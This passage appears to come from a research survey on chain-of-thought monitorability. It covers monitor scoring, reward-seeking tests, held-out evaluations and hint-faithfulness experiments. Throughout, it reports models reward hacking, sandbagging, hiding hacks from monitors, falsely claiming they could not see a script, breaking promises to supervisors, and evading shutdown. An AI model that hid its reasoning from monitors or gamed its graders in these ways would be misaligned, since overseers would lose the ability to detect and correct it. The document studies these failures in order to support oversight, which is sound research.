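The other change concerns false alarms. A monitor usually finds it easier to clear runs from the comparison model than honest runs from the hacking model. With all these runs in one pool, good results on the first group could hide bad results on the second. The score therefore takes the geometric mean of two separate rates, TNR₁ for the hacking model's honest runs and TNR₀ for all the comparison model's runs:

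intervention g-mean² = corrected TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

On the coding task, gpt-oss-20b had hack rates of 0.67 with the faulty reward and 0.15 with the true one, so R = (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67 ≈ 0.78. Suppose the monitor flags 30% of the hacks and both true negative rates are 0.95. The corrected true positive rate is then 0.30 / 0.78 ≈ 0.39, and the score is 0.39 × 0.95 ≈ 0.37.

This correction is generous to the monitor. Out of 100 hacks in the example, suppose the faulty reward caused 78 and the other 22 would have happened anyway. The monitor flags 30. If all 30 are among the 78, it caught 38% of the hacks that matter. But if it flagged all 22 of the others, it caught only 8 of the 78, or about 10%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the corrected TPR is only an upper bound and derive the matching lower bound:

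lower bound = (TPR + R − 1) / R, or 0 if this is negative

In the example, the true figure is between 0.10 and 0.39, and more runs would not narrow the range. The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. On one of Fu and colleagues' tasks, training a model to be more open raised its score by 12.45 points out of 100 using the upper bound, but lowered it by 6.22 using the lower bound. If the comparison model never hacks, R is 1 and the two bounds are equal. This is true of Yan and Hewitt's word-limit and judging tasks, so the correction did not cause the low scores there, which were 0.31 at best.

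By design, the score does not measure how often the model hacks. If a penalty halved the hack rate and the remaining hacks were just as visible in the reasoning, g-mean² would stay roughly the same. If the penalty removed the extra hacking, R would be zero and the score would be undefined. g-mean² therefore can't show whether a penalty removed the behaviour unless the hack rates appear beside it.

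Guan and colleagues designed the score for a suite of 13 evaluations, most of which change the prompt or the task rather than the training. In intervention evaluations, a model answers the same question with and without an addition, such as a hint, and the monitor has to detect the addition's influence. Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems for which experts have listed the theorems that any known solution needs. When the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of the listed solutions in its reasoning. Outcome-property evaluations, which include the impossible tasks, take their labels from what the model did. Other developers have adopted the suite, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to compare a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash.

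Guan and colleagues also tried it on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained with a penalty for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks and did not drop on the other 12 evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because the topics rarely came up during training. They rewarded another model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and it became much harder to monitor. Its reasoning became far shorter and later included filler such as the single word "Weasel". The scores alone do not show whether either model misbehaved less often.

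The same work shows why tasks with clear labels matter. Monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did much worse than monitors that saw only its chain of thought. The outcome of an impossible task reveals the behaviour, but the outcomes of most ordinary tasks do not. A developer who has lost the information in the reasoning therefore cannot count on a monitor to recover it from the actions.

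### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the hacks more visible without knowing in advance what they were. They first use a training run to work out what gets rewarded. Every ten steps, they sample answers to 50 held-out prompts, and at the end they pick the five prompts whose rewards varied the most. They give a language model the answers to those five prompts, with their scores, and use it to generate eight descriptions of the reward. They keep the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt.

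They then restart training, with the description in the prompt for half of the runs. In each update, they treat every run as a response to the original prompt, without the description, so the model learns to write about the reward even when the prompt doesn't describe it. Including the description in every prompt did not work in early experiments. Nearly all the runs discussed the reward, whether they scored well or badly, so training did not favour discussing it.

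The table gives the averages for the three models, all trained on the faulty reward.

| Task | Hack rate before | Hack rate after | g-mean² before | g-mean² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Biased judging | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Incomplete code tests | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%, with reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still hacked nearly as often as before, and most of the drop in the average hack rate came from gpt-oss-120b, whose rate on the word-limit task fell from 1.00 to 0.45. This is the reverse of silencing, in which models keep the behaviour but mention it less.

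The gains came with more false alarms. On the judging task, the comparison models learned to write that they should give an even split regardless of quality. That was the correct aim for these pairs of answers, but the monitor sometimes flagged it as a hack. On the coding task, some false alarms came from how programs were labelled. A program that fails all ten tests counts as honest, so if a model intended to write faulty code and its program failed every test, the monitor was marked wrong for correctly detecting that intent.

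A second score avoids that problem because it is based only on whether a run came from a model trained on the faulty reward. On average, it rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the intervention score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The method can help a developer discover a faulty reward, but the developer still has to correct it to stop the hacking.

### Behaviours that depend on a motive

Some behaviours are defined by why the model acted, so a single output cannot show whether they occurred. A wrong answer, for example, may be an honest mistake or sandbagging. Guan and colleagues compare prompts with and without a reason to underperform, which can reveal sandbagging across many runs but not whether any one answer was sandbagged.

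Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research use a more elaborate comparison to study reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores its outputs. A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which a model can do without any idea of what the grader rewards. For example, it may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" out of habit.

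A model's chain of thought does not always show that it is seeking reward. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training discussed the grader in 30–32% of runs, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The test changes what a model believes about the grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues change the belief by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treat the grader's preference as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may not believe it or may recognise a test.

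Changing this one belief is not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In an early version of the test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured one style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used that style.

The final design therefore sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and the company's leadership prefers style B. Another copy learns the opposite. The measure is the difference in how often they use style A:

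grader gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The main results are differences in log-odds rather than in raw rates, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted, perhaps because the original model already tended to do so. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. This training increased the average gap on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but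 only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

They then applied the test to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

The same approach works for honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to complete the work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

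| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. An ordinary test of honesty could have missed this dependence if the model had assumed the test rewarded honesty.

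The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may favour one side by accident, for example by making its preference more believable. That could distort the size of a gap but would not easily explain why the gap grew when the documents stayed the same. The extra training could have changed the models in other ways, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare them with the originals on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

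In principle, the test could show whether a penalty on mentioning the grader had changed a model's motive. A penalised model that had only stopped mentioning the grader should have about the same gap as its comparison model, while one that had lost the motive should have a smaller gap. But a small gap could also mean that the documents had failed to change what the model believed while it worked. The models sometimes failed to recall the implanted beliefs during a task, even when they could state them if asked, and the method needed many adjustments before it gave reliable results.

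## Testing on tasks the penalty never touched

Training fits a model closely to its training tasks, so its behaviour on those tasks may not hold elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on date functions and penalises mentions of special-casing. With practice, the pass rate of the model's general solutions rises from 40% to 95%, and the model stops special-casing because it gains almost nothing by it. Tests on date functions would show a real fall in special-casing, but the model might still do it as often as before on tax calculations it can't solve.

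Training tasks can also make silencing look broader than it is. If one shortcut works on every training problem, the model may learn to use it without writing about it, yet still write about an unfamiliar shortcut before trying it.

Both problems are reasons to test on held-out tasks, where neither the penalty nor the training reward ever applied. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that a measure of good behaviour is much more useful for evaluation if developers have not trained on it, because training on it also favours misbehaviour that the measure cannot detect.

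### Choosing what to hold out

In the basic design, the developer trains on all but one family of tasks, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each family has been left out once. The rotation matters because transfer can differ greatly between tasks. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets that rewarded bad behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds, and tested it on four others. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled five answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest reward. Hacking on the unseen datasets rose 2.6-fold on average, but the increase ranged from 1 percentage point on an email task to 19 on a task about choosing code. If they had tested only on the email task, they would have seen little transfer.

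Five of the eight datasets also came in a version where the honest answer earned the most reward. A developer can use such versions as a control, because a model that has learned to seek reward should answer them honestly, while one that has only become worse at the task will do badly on both versions.

Held-out tasks also differ in how hard they are to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to hack did so less often on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems, probably because LeetCode is harder to hack. A low hacking rate on a difficult held-out task is therefore weak evidence that the penalty removed the behaviour, unless a comparison model hacks more on the same task.

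The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some used for fine-tuning and others held out for testing. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's gpt-oss models hacked more on the held-out exploits whether or not the prompt asked them to. Qwen models showed this increase only when asked to hack, so a test with a neutral prompt would have missed what they had learned.

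A developer should also rewrite some held-out tasks in a new format, in case the model has tied its behaviour to the layout of the training prompts. Other held-out tasks should have higher stakes than anything in training. In *School of Reward Hacks*, models that learned to exploit harmless tasks went on to hack in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated misbehaviour, such as evading shutdown. The developer should make these changes one at a time, because if the task family, format and stakes all change together, any of them could explain a difference in the results.

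All this has to be repeated over several random seeds, which means training many models. Four rounds with four seeds require 16 penalised models, and each needs a counterpart trained on the task reward alone, for a total of 32.

### Silence that carried over to new tasks

In *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues used much of this design on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. On their training tasks, the penalised models hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether the models would do the same on tasks not used in training.

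Four multiple-choice tasks were adapted from the 2024 datasets. In each, a labelled block in the prompt contains leaked information. The model is instructed to ignore this information but is rewarded for answers that use it.

- **Revealing score.** A general-knowledge question comes with leaked scores from a grader, which favour a wrong answer.
- **Factual sycophancy.** The user states a belief before asking a question, and agreeing with it earns the reward.
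- **Code selection.** The rewarded answer is a faulty function that passes a narrow set of leaked tests.
- **World-affecting reward.** The rewarded option is morally wrong but benefits the user.

Each model trained on three of these tasks, along with 800 general-knowledge questions intended to keep its other behaviour steady. A language model penalised text that revealed the hack, scoring the chain of thought in some runs and only the summary that follows it in others. Mitrani and colleagues then tested each model on the task left out of its training and on a medical task that no model had trained on, where the user holds a false and dangerous belief about treatment.

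The models also hacked on the unseen tasks, where the monitor's detection rate stayed near zero. The same happened when the penalty applied only to the summary, even though no monitor had scored those models' reasoning. In one medical example, the model wrote as if it were unsure about basic first aid for burns, then chose the essential oils the user believed in.

This professed confusion was one of three patterns in the reasoning. Some chains contained only loosely relevant remarks, such as comments on the prompt's grammar. Others looked like ordinary work on the question but still arrived at the rewarded answer. A monitor trained to recognise one of these patterns might miss the others, but counting how often the model picks the leaked answer works for all three. On four-option questions, a model that was really guessing would pick the leaked answer about a quarter of the time, so a much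 higher rate shows that the leak influenced it.

The models might have learned only a rule about the labelled block. To check, Mitrani and colleagues moved the leaked information into ordinary prose. With Qwen3-8B and a penalty on the chain of thought, the silence still carried over when the left-out task was code selection or revealing score. It did not carry over to factual sycophancy, and it did not carry over consistently to the world-affecting task. So at least some of the silence seems to depend on the format.

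The clearest of four runs gives little evidence of how common the effect is, since an effect that occurred in only a quarter of training runs would still appear at least once in four runs 68% of the time. Some of the silence may also have come from learning to hack, as in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, and there was no comparison model trained on the task reward alone to rule this out. These tasks also do not need written reasoning. A model can follow a leaked answer in a single step, so the results do not show whether silence would carry over to hacks that take many steps to plan.

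Even so, a developer cannot assume that a model will go back to mentioning its hacks as soon as it meets an unfamiliar task.

### When the penalty applies only to the answer

The runs with a penalty on the summary built on earlier experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025). In one of these, Qwen3-4B had to find the size of the largest island of 1s in a grid and submit it to a checking script. The researchers had added a random number to the correct answer stored in the script, so submitting the correct size always failed. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer or altering the script.

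They then penalised the phrase "ground truth", which matched the name of the variable holding the answer, whenever it appeared in the model's output. The phrase almost disappeared from the chain of thought too, and the model passed as often as before. However, Tomek Korbak noted in a comment that a penalty on a single word may just make the model less likely to produce that word anywhere.

Another version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. GPT-4.1-mini judged the model's explanations, with the commands removed, and penalised any talk of reading the script. In most of these runs, the model claimed that it could not see the script's code, even though it read the code in the same turn. The judge's score for such talk in the reasoning was about 0.13, compared with 0.32 without the penalty. But the pass rate was also 11 points lower, and Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind,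 suggested that the penalty might have removed some of the cheating. In reply, lukemarks reported a run four times as long, in which the score fell to 0.05 and the model passed 87% of the time, up from an average of 82.6% in the shorter penalised runs. Since passing required cheating, cheating was still very common in that run, though talk of it had nearly vanished.

Shah also pointed out that the hack was easy, that the model needed it every time to earn the reward, and that there was only one task. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) later addressed the single-task limitation in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*. They used three tasks, averaged ten runs for each result and included models trained on the task reward alone. They penalised something in the output and applied the same check to the chain of thought without training on it.

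| Task | Model | Penalised in the output | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an answer that is stored in a checking script | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier" or, in other runs, talk of reading the script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, though the answers were still nearly always correct |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared |
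| Answering questions whose randomly chosen answer is given in a hint | Qwen3-4B | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint |

The way reinforcement learning assigns credit explains how this can happen. Let T be the task reward, P the penalty on the output, q the question, c the chain of thought and o the output. In its simplest form, the training update has two parts:

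change from the reasoning = (T − P) × ∇ log π(c | q)

change from the output = (T − P) × ∇ log π(o | q, c)

π is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's weights to make that text more likely. P depends only on the output, but it also appears in the first line, so training reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to unpenalised outputs. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover. The second line changes the same weights as the first, so what the model learns about its outputs can carry over to its reasoning. They call this parametric spillover.

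They tested a remedy for each route. Reward targeting removes P from the first line, so that only the task reward shapes the reasoning. Mind & Face has one model write the reasoning and another write the output, so that the two lines change different weights. Together, the remedies fully restored the mentions on the script task and brought back most of the expanded derivatives, while the training reward stayed high. On the hint task, each remedy alone kept the mentions but lowered the training reward, and the two together reduced that reward almost to zero. In the earlier research note, using separate models alone had increased mentions in only 5 of 10 runs on the "ground truth" task.

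In the polynomial task, the penalty removed the behaviour. The penalised behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative, and the model stopped doing this while still factoring the derivative correctly. One of the researchers agreed with a commenter that this result was not an example of obfuscation. The other two tasks are evidence of silencing because a model could not reliably earn the task reward without the behaviour that its reasoning no longer mentioned.

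These experiments limit what can count as a held-out task. If training penalised certain content in the answers to a task, it may also have changed the reasoning, even if nobody scored the reasoning. Developers routinely train models on how good their answers look across a wide range of requests, so there may be few held-out tasks for a released model. The effect may be small in practice, though, because OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of frontier models in 2025 did not appear to make them meaningfully harder to monitor.

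### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

A KL penalty also puts pressure on the reasoning, in this case on every token of every training task. It acts like a small extra reward for each token:

extra reward = −β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives the token, and p_start is the probability the starting model gave it. In the UK AISI experiments where this penalty left more of the reasoning inconsistent with the code, β was 0.02 and the penalty contributed only 2–3% of the training loss.

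A rough calculation shows how such a small term could matter. Suppose the trained model writes a sentence about a hack with probability 0.9, and the starting model would have written it with probability 0.001. The term then subtracts 0.02 × ln(900), or about 0.14, from the reward. Passing the tests added 4, so this deduction would hardly discourage hacking. But a hack without the sentence gets the same 4 and avoids the deduction. Omitting the sentence does increase the deduction for the code, because the starting model would rarely write hacking code after honest-looking reasoning. The omission therefore raises the total reward only if the deduction for the reasoning falls by more than the deduction for the code rises. The team's measurements fit this account, since the reasoning had drifted less from the starting model when it did not match the code.

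*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that monitorability collapsed in its experiments when a reward on the reasoning text conflicted with the reward on the output, and stayed high otherwise. UK AISI argues that a KL penalty can create such a conflict even if the developer never meant to reward or penalise the reasoning.

The finding comes from very few runs. Golechha and colleagues first noticed it when comparing individual runs, and declined to claim an effect without more seeds. The prompt in those runs told the models that their reasoning must be faithful to their output. The follow-up included only four comparisons, three with Olmo-3-32B and one with Qwen-2.5-32B, and all four supported the finding. If the penalty made no difference and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, all four would support it one time in 16. Every run used the same three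 simple hacks, which worked on all the problems.

Applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved the share of runs where the reasoning and the code did not match. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever they did not match removed nearly all the mismatches, but the team used the same judge to apply this penalty and to measure the result. A held-out test would need a different judge, because the model may have learned to satisfy this one.

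The models that wrote about their hacks also showed about three times as much misalignment on other tests as the models that hacked silently. The earlier experiments had used tests such as whether a model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. The silent models may have memorised three tricks rather than acquired a general tendency to misbehave. Or their misalignment may have been harder to detect because they did not write about their goals, as Golechha and colleagues had warned. A model that hacks constantly and silently on its training tasks can therefore still show a low rate of misbehaviour on held-out tests.

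### Reading a partial transfer

Training can also reduce an unwanted behaviour on tasks well outside the training set. In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a project with OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini learned to cite and apply written rules against deceptive or covert actions. The training used a narrow set of tasks, while the 26 test evaluations covered other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage, sandbagging and reward hacking. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This training taught the models to reason about rules, so it does not show what a penalty on mentions would do. But the models took fewer covert actions on tasks unlike those in training, and learning only to stop mentioning such actions could not produce that drop.

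The models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. After training, o3 wrote about being evaluated in 4.5% of runs, up from 2.3%, and further experiments showed that such reasoning makes it less likely to act covertly. Even if all the additional runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would explain only about 2 points of the nearly 13-point fall in the rate of covert actions. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and these figures don't measure how often that happened.

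Apollo Research also found that further training on capabilities raised o4-mini's rate from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original 8.7%, but the increase means developers should repeat the held-out tests on the finished model.

With a penalty on the reasoning, removal and silence may carry over to different extents. Suppose the comparison model special-cases in 40% of runs on every kind of task and mentions it in 75% of those, which gives 30% flagged runs and 10% silent ones. The penalised model might produce these results:

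| Tasks | Behaviour rate | Mention rate | Flagged runs | Silent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |
| New family, same format | 25% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| New family, new format | 38% | 70% | 27% | 11% |

The penalty seems to have worked fairly well on the training tasks, since the model had fewer silent runs than the comparison model. In the new family with the same format, only about a third of the fall in special-casing carried over on the logarithmic scale (ln(25/40) / ln(10/40) ≈ 0.34), but the silence carried over in full. As a result, silent special-casing is twice as common there as it would have been without the penalty. In the new format, both effects nearly disappear, so the model special-cases almost as often as the comparison model, but the monitor catches most of it.

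Averaging the two held-out rows would hide this difference. The average silent rate would be about 16%, but users who write in the training format would encounter a rate of 20%. It is better to report each task separately and to rely on the monitor only for the kinds of task where mentions have survived.

The developer should run the comparison model on a task before using it in such a comparison. The task cannot detect removal if that model rarely shows the behaviour, or silencing if it rarely mentions the behaviour. Some tasks should also require written planning, since many existing tests don't. UK AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always come up with the hacks in several test suites, including *EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench*, without writing any reasoning first.

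The best evidence that the penalty removed the behaviour would be a low rate of it on tasks where the comparison model still misbehaves often. That result would need to hold across new task families, formats and stakes, and over several seeds. If one of those tasks reveals a problem and the developer adds it to the training set, the developer will need to replace it with a new task when testing the next version of the model.

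## Adding a hint and checking whether the model admits using it

On an unfamiliar task, a developer may not know whether a model took a shortcut, or which one, so it is hard to say what the reasoning should have mentioned. A hint test avoids this problem by adding a cue that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue is the likely reason, and the developer can check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

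*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test. It showed that cues such as an authority's suggested answer changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

### The four steps

In *Lie to Me*, Young ran the test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For each model, question and cue, the steps were:

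1. Ask the plain question and record the answer. Suppose the model chooses B, which is correct.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, say C.
3. Keep the case if the model has switched to C. If it stays with B or moves to D, it did not follow the cue.
4. Check whether the chain of thought credits the cue.

In this test, the behaviour rate is the share of questions on which the model follows the cue, and the mention rate is the share of those cases in which the model credits the cue in its reasoning. Averaged over the cues, the rate of switching to the hinted answer ranged from 20.2% of runs (MiniMax-M2.5) to 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B). Young used the same wrong answer for every cue on a given question, so differences between cues could not come from some wrong answers being more tempting than others.

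Most studies choose from a small stock of cues:

| Cue | What the developer adds |
|---|---|
| Authority | A remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C |
| User opinion | A remark from the user, who thinks the answer is C |
| Previous answer | A claim that the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation |
| Leaked key | Invented metadata that lists C as the answer |
| Grader code | A checking function that accepts only C |
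| Unauthorised access | A message that the model has gained access to a system it should not be in, and that the answer is C |
| Visual pattern | A black square beside the right answer in each worked example, and beside C in the real question |

Studies differ on what counts as crediting a cue. The judge in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) accepts any reference to a professor or academic authority. *CRoS* (2026) requires the model to acknowledge in its reasoning that the hint influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to state in its reasoning a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. Its judge scores the reasoning without seeing the answer, and the answer without seeing the reasoning, so neither verdict can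 influence the other. The same text can pass the loosest of these criteria and fail the strictest, even if the judge makes no errors.

### Switches that would have happened anyway

A model sometimes switches to the hinted answer without using the hint. Its answers can vary between runs, and an added sentence can change a close decision regardless of its content. The model has no use of the hint to report in these cases, but the test counts each one as an omission, so it underestimates how often the model admits using hints.

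Switches to the other answers give an estimate of how often this happens. On a question with n options, the model starts with one, the cue points to another, and n − 2 remain. The cue gives the model no reason to move to any of those, so switches to them are presumably chance. If chance switches spread evenly over the options, the hinted answer gets as many as each of the others:

chance switches to the hinted answer = switches to other answers / (n − 2)

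corrected mention rate = mentions / (switches to the hinted answer − chance switches), up to a maximum of 1

This is the correction in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), written there in terms of rates. If p is the rate of switching to the hinted answer and q the rate of switching to any other, the share of hinted switches that the hint caused is:

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

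Dividing the uncorrected mention rate by α gives the corrected one.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 four-option questions, each with a cue pointing to an answer that the model did not give at first. The model switches to the hinted answer 300 times and to one of the other two options 60 times. In 75 of the 300 switches to the hinted answer, it credits the cue in its reasoning. An estimated 60 / 2 = 30 of the 300 switches happened by chance, which leaves 270 that the cue caused (α = 0.9). Correcting for chance raises the mention rate from 75 / 300 = 25% to 75 / 270 = 27.8%. The model therefore followed the cue on about 27% of all questions, including 19.5% where it did not acknowledge doing so.

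The correction is small here because the model follows the cue far more often than it switches by chance. If it had switched to the hinted answer 40 times and to other answers 90 times, the estimate of chance switches to the hinted answer would be 45. Because that is more than the 40 observed, the test could not measure a mention rate.

Chance switches may also be spread unevenly across the answers, particularly if the hint points to the correct one, because a model that got the question wrong may solve it on a second attempt. If the true number of chance switches to the hinted answer in the example were 80 instead of 30, the mention rate would be 75 / 220, or 34%. A developer can estimate how often these switches happen by asking the question several times without the hint and counting how often the answer changes to the hinted one.

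Other designs make chance matches rare. *CRoS* uses wrong hints, and only on questions that the model answers correctly without them, so a switch to the hinted answer is less likely to be an ordinary mistake. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is much less likely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

In their 2025 work on training models to admit reward hacking, Turpin and colleagues asked each question twice, with the cue pointing to a different answer each time. They counted the model as influenced only if it followed the cue both times. A model guessing at random among four options would match a single cue a quarter of the time, but both cues only one time in 16. This test also works on questions where the model would have picked the hinted answer anyway, which are unusable in the plain comparison.

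### How often reasoning models omit the hint

Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with both correct and incorrect hints. Averaged across the kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Instead of mentioning the hint, the models often built a false case for the hinted answer. They also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

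The researchers thought that training on difficult problems might raise the mention rate, since a model that relies more on its written reasoning might also state more of its reasons there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems and rewarded correct results. At first, the mention rate rose relative to its starting point by 63% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, and much more training did not raise it further.

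They also built training environments that rewarded Claude for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. Claude learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of these environments it mentioned the hints in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These environments rewarded the answer and did not penalise mentions. As in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the task reward alone could therefore explain mention rates this low in a penalised model.

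All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without written reasoning. Anthropic notes that on harder tasks, a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also addresses a dispute over whether failing to mention a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful.

### Why one kind of cue is not enough

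R1 mentioned the hints more often than Claude on average, but Anthropic found the reverse in the group of hints that included unauthorised access. Claude mentioned these 41% of the time, well above its average, and R1 only 19%, well below its own. A developer who used only this group would have concluded that Claude was the more open model.

Young's larger study found similar differences between cues, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge:

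| Cue | Cases where a model followed it | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| Authority | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Leaked key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to mention cues that put them under social pressure and most likely to mention cues that involved breaking a rule. Young had instead expected them to mention subtle cues, such as metadata, less often than obvious ones. The differences between cues were even larger within individual models. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the grader in 96.4% of cases but the professor in only 24.2%. gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest mention rate overall, at 84.9%, but mentioned the answer it had supposedly given earlier in only 16.7% of cases.

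An overall mention rate therefore depends on which cues a model follows. In Young's study, the grader and unauthorised-access cues account for 59% of the cases, which raises the overall rate to 69.7%. The rate would be 63.3% if each of the five cues had equal weight.

An overall mention rate can mislead a developer who compares models before and after a penalty. Suppose a model follows a grader cue 300 times and mentions it in 80% of those cases, and follows an authority cue 300 times and mentions it in 30%. Its overall mention rate is 55%. After a penalty, it follows the grader cue only 60 times and the authority cue as often as before, with the same mention rate for each. The overall rate falls to 38%, which looks as if the penalty suppressed mentions of the cues, although the only change is that the model follows the grader cue less. Reporting the mention rate for each cue separately avoids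 this mistake.

The way a cue reaches the model also matters. Gema and colleagues used cues about a user's preferences, such as whether the user is politically liberal or conservative. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up. Some cues summarized the preference, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

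All 15 open models tested were less likely to say they were tailoring the answer when the cue came through a tool rather than a user message, or when they had to infer the preference. The gap in how often they said so between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. How often the answers matched the preference varied much less, staying between 43% and 58% of runs under every condition when averaged over the models.

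The models probably did not overlook the harder cues. Gema and colleagues gave 11 of them the cue alone and asked which preference it pointed to, and each answered correctly more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help, since it changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 7 points.

These were matters of opinion, where tailoring an answer to the user is not necessarily misconduct, so the rates do not apply directly to reward hacking. But a coding agent gets much of its information from files and command output, so a test that puts every cue in the user's message could make the agent look more open about what influences it than it is in practice.

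### Whether mention rates have risen

DeepSeek-R1's rate of admitting that it used a hint was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but the increase is not evidence that models have become more open, since both studies tested nominally the same model. Young offers three likely explanations: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model behind the service he used, and a judge with a broader idea of acknowledgement. Using Claude 3 Opus, an older model, as the judge yields far fewer admissions than using Claude Opus 4.8 on the same R1 transcripts.

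Comparisons within one study are more useful. In Young's results, newer DeepSeek and Qwen models mentioned their hints more often than older ones. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% for R1 to 89.9% for V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen's from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. Both rates also rose under his other scoring method. The number of parameters in use accounted for only about 7% of the variation between models, and the two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, were 25 points apart.

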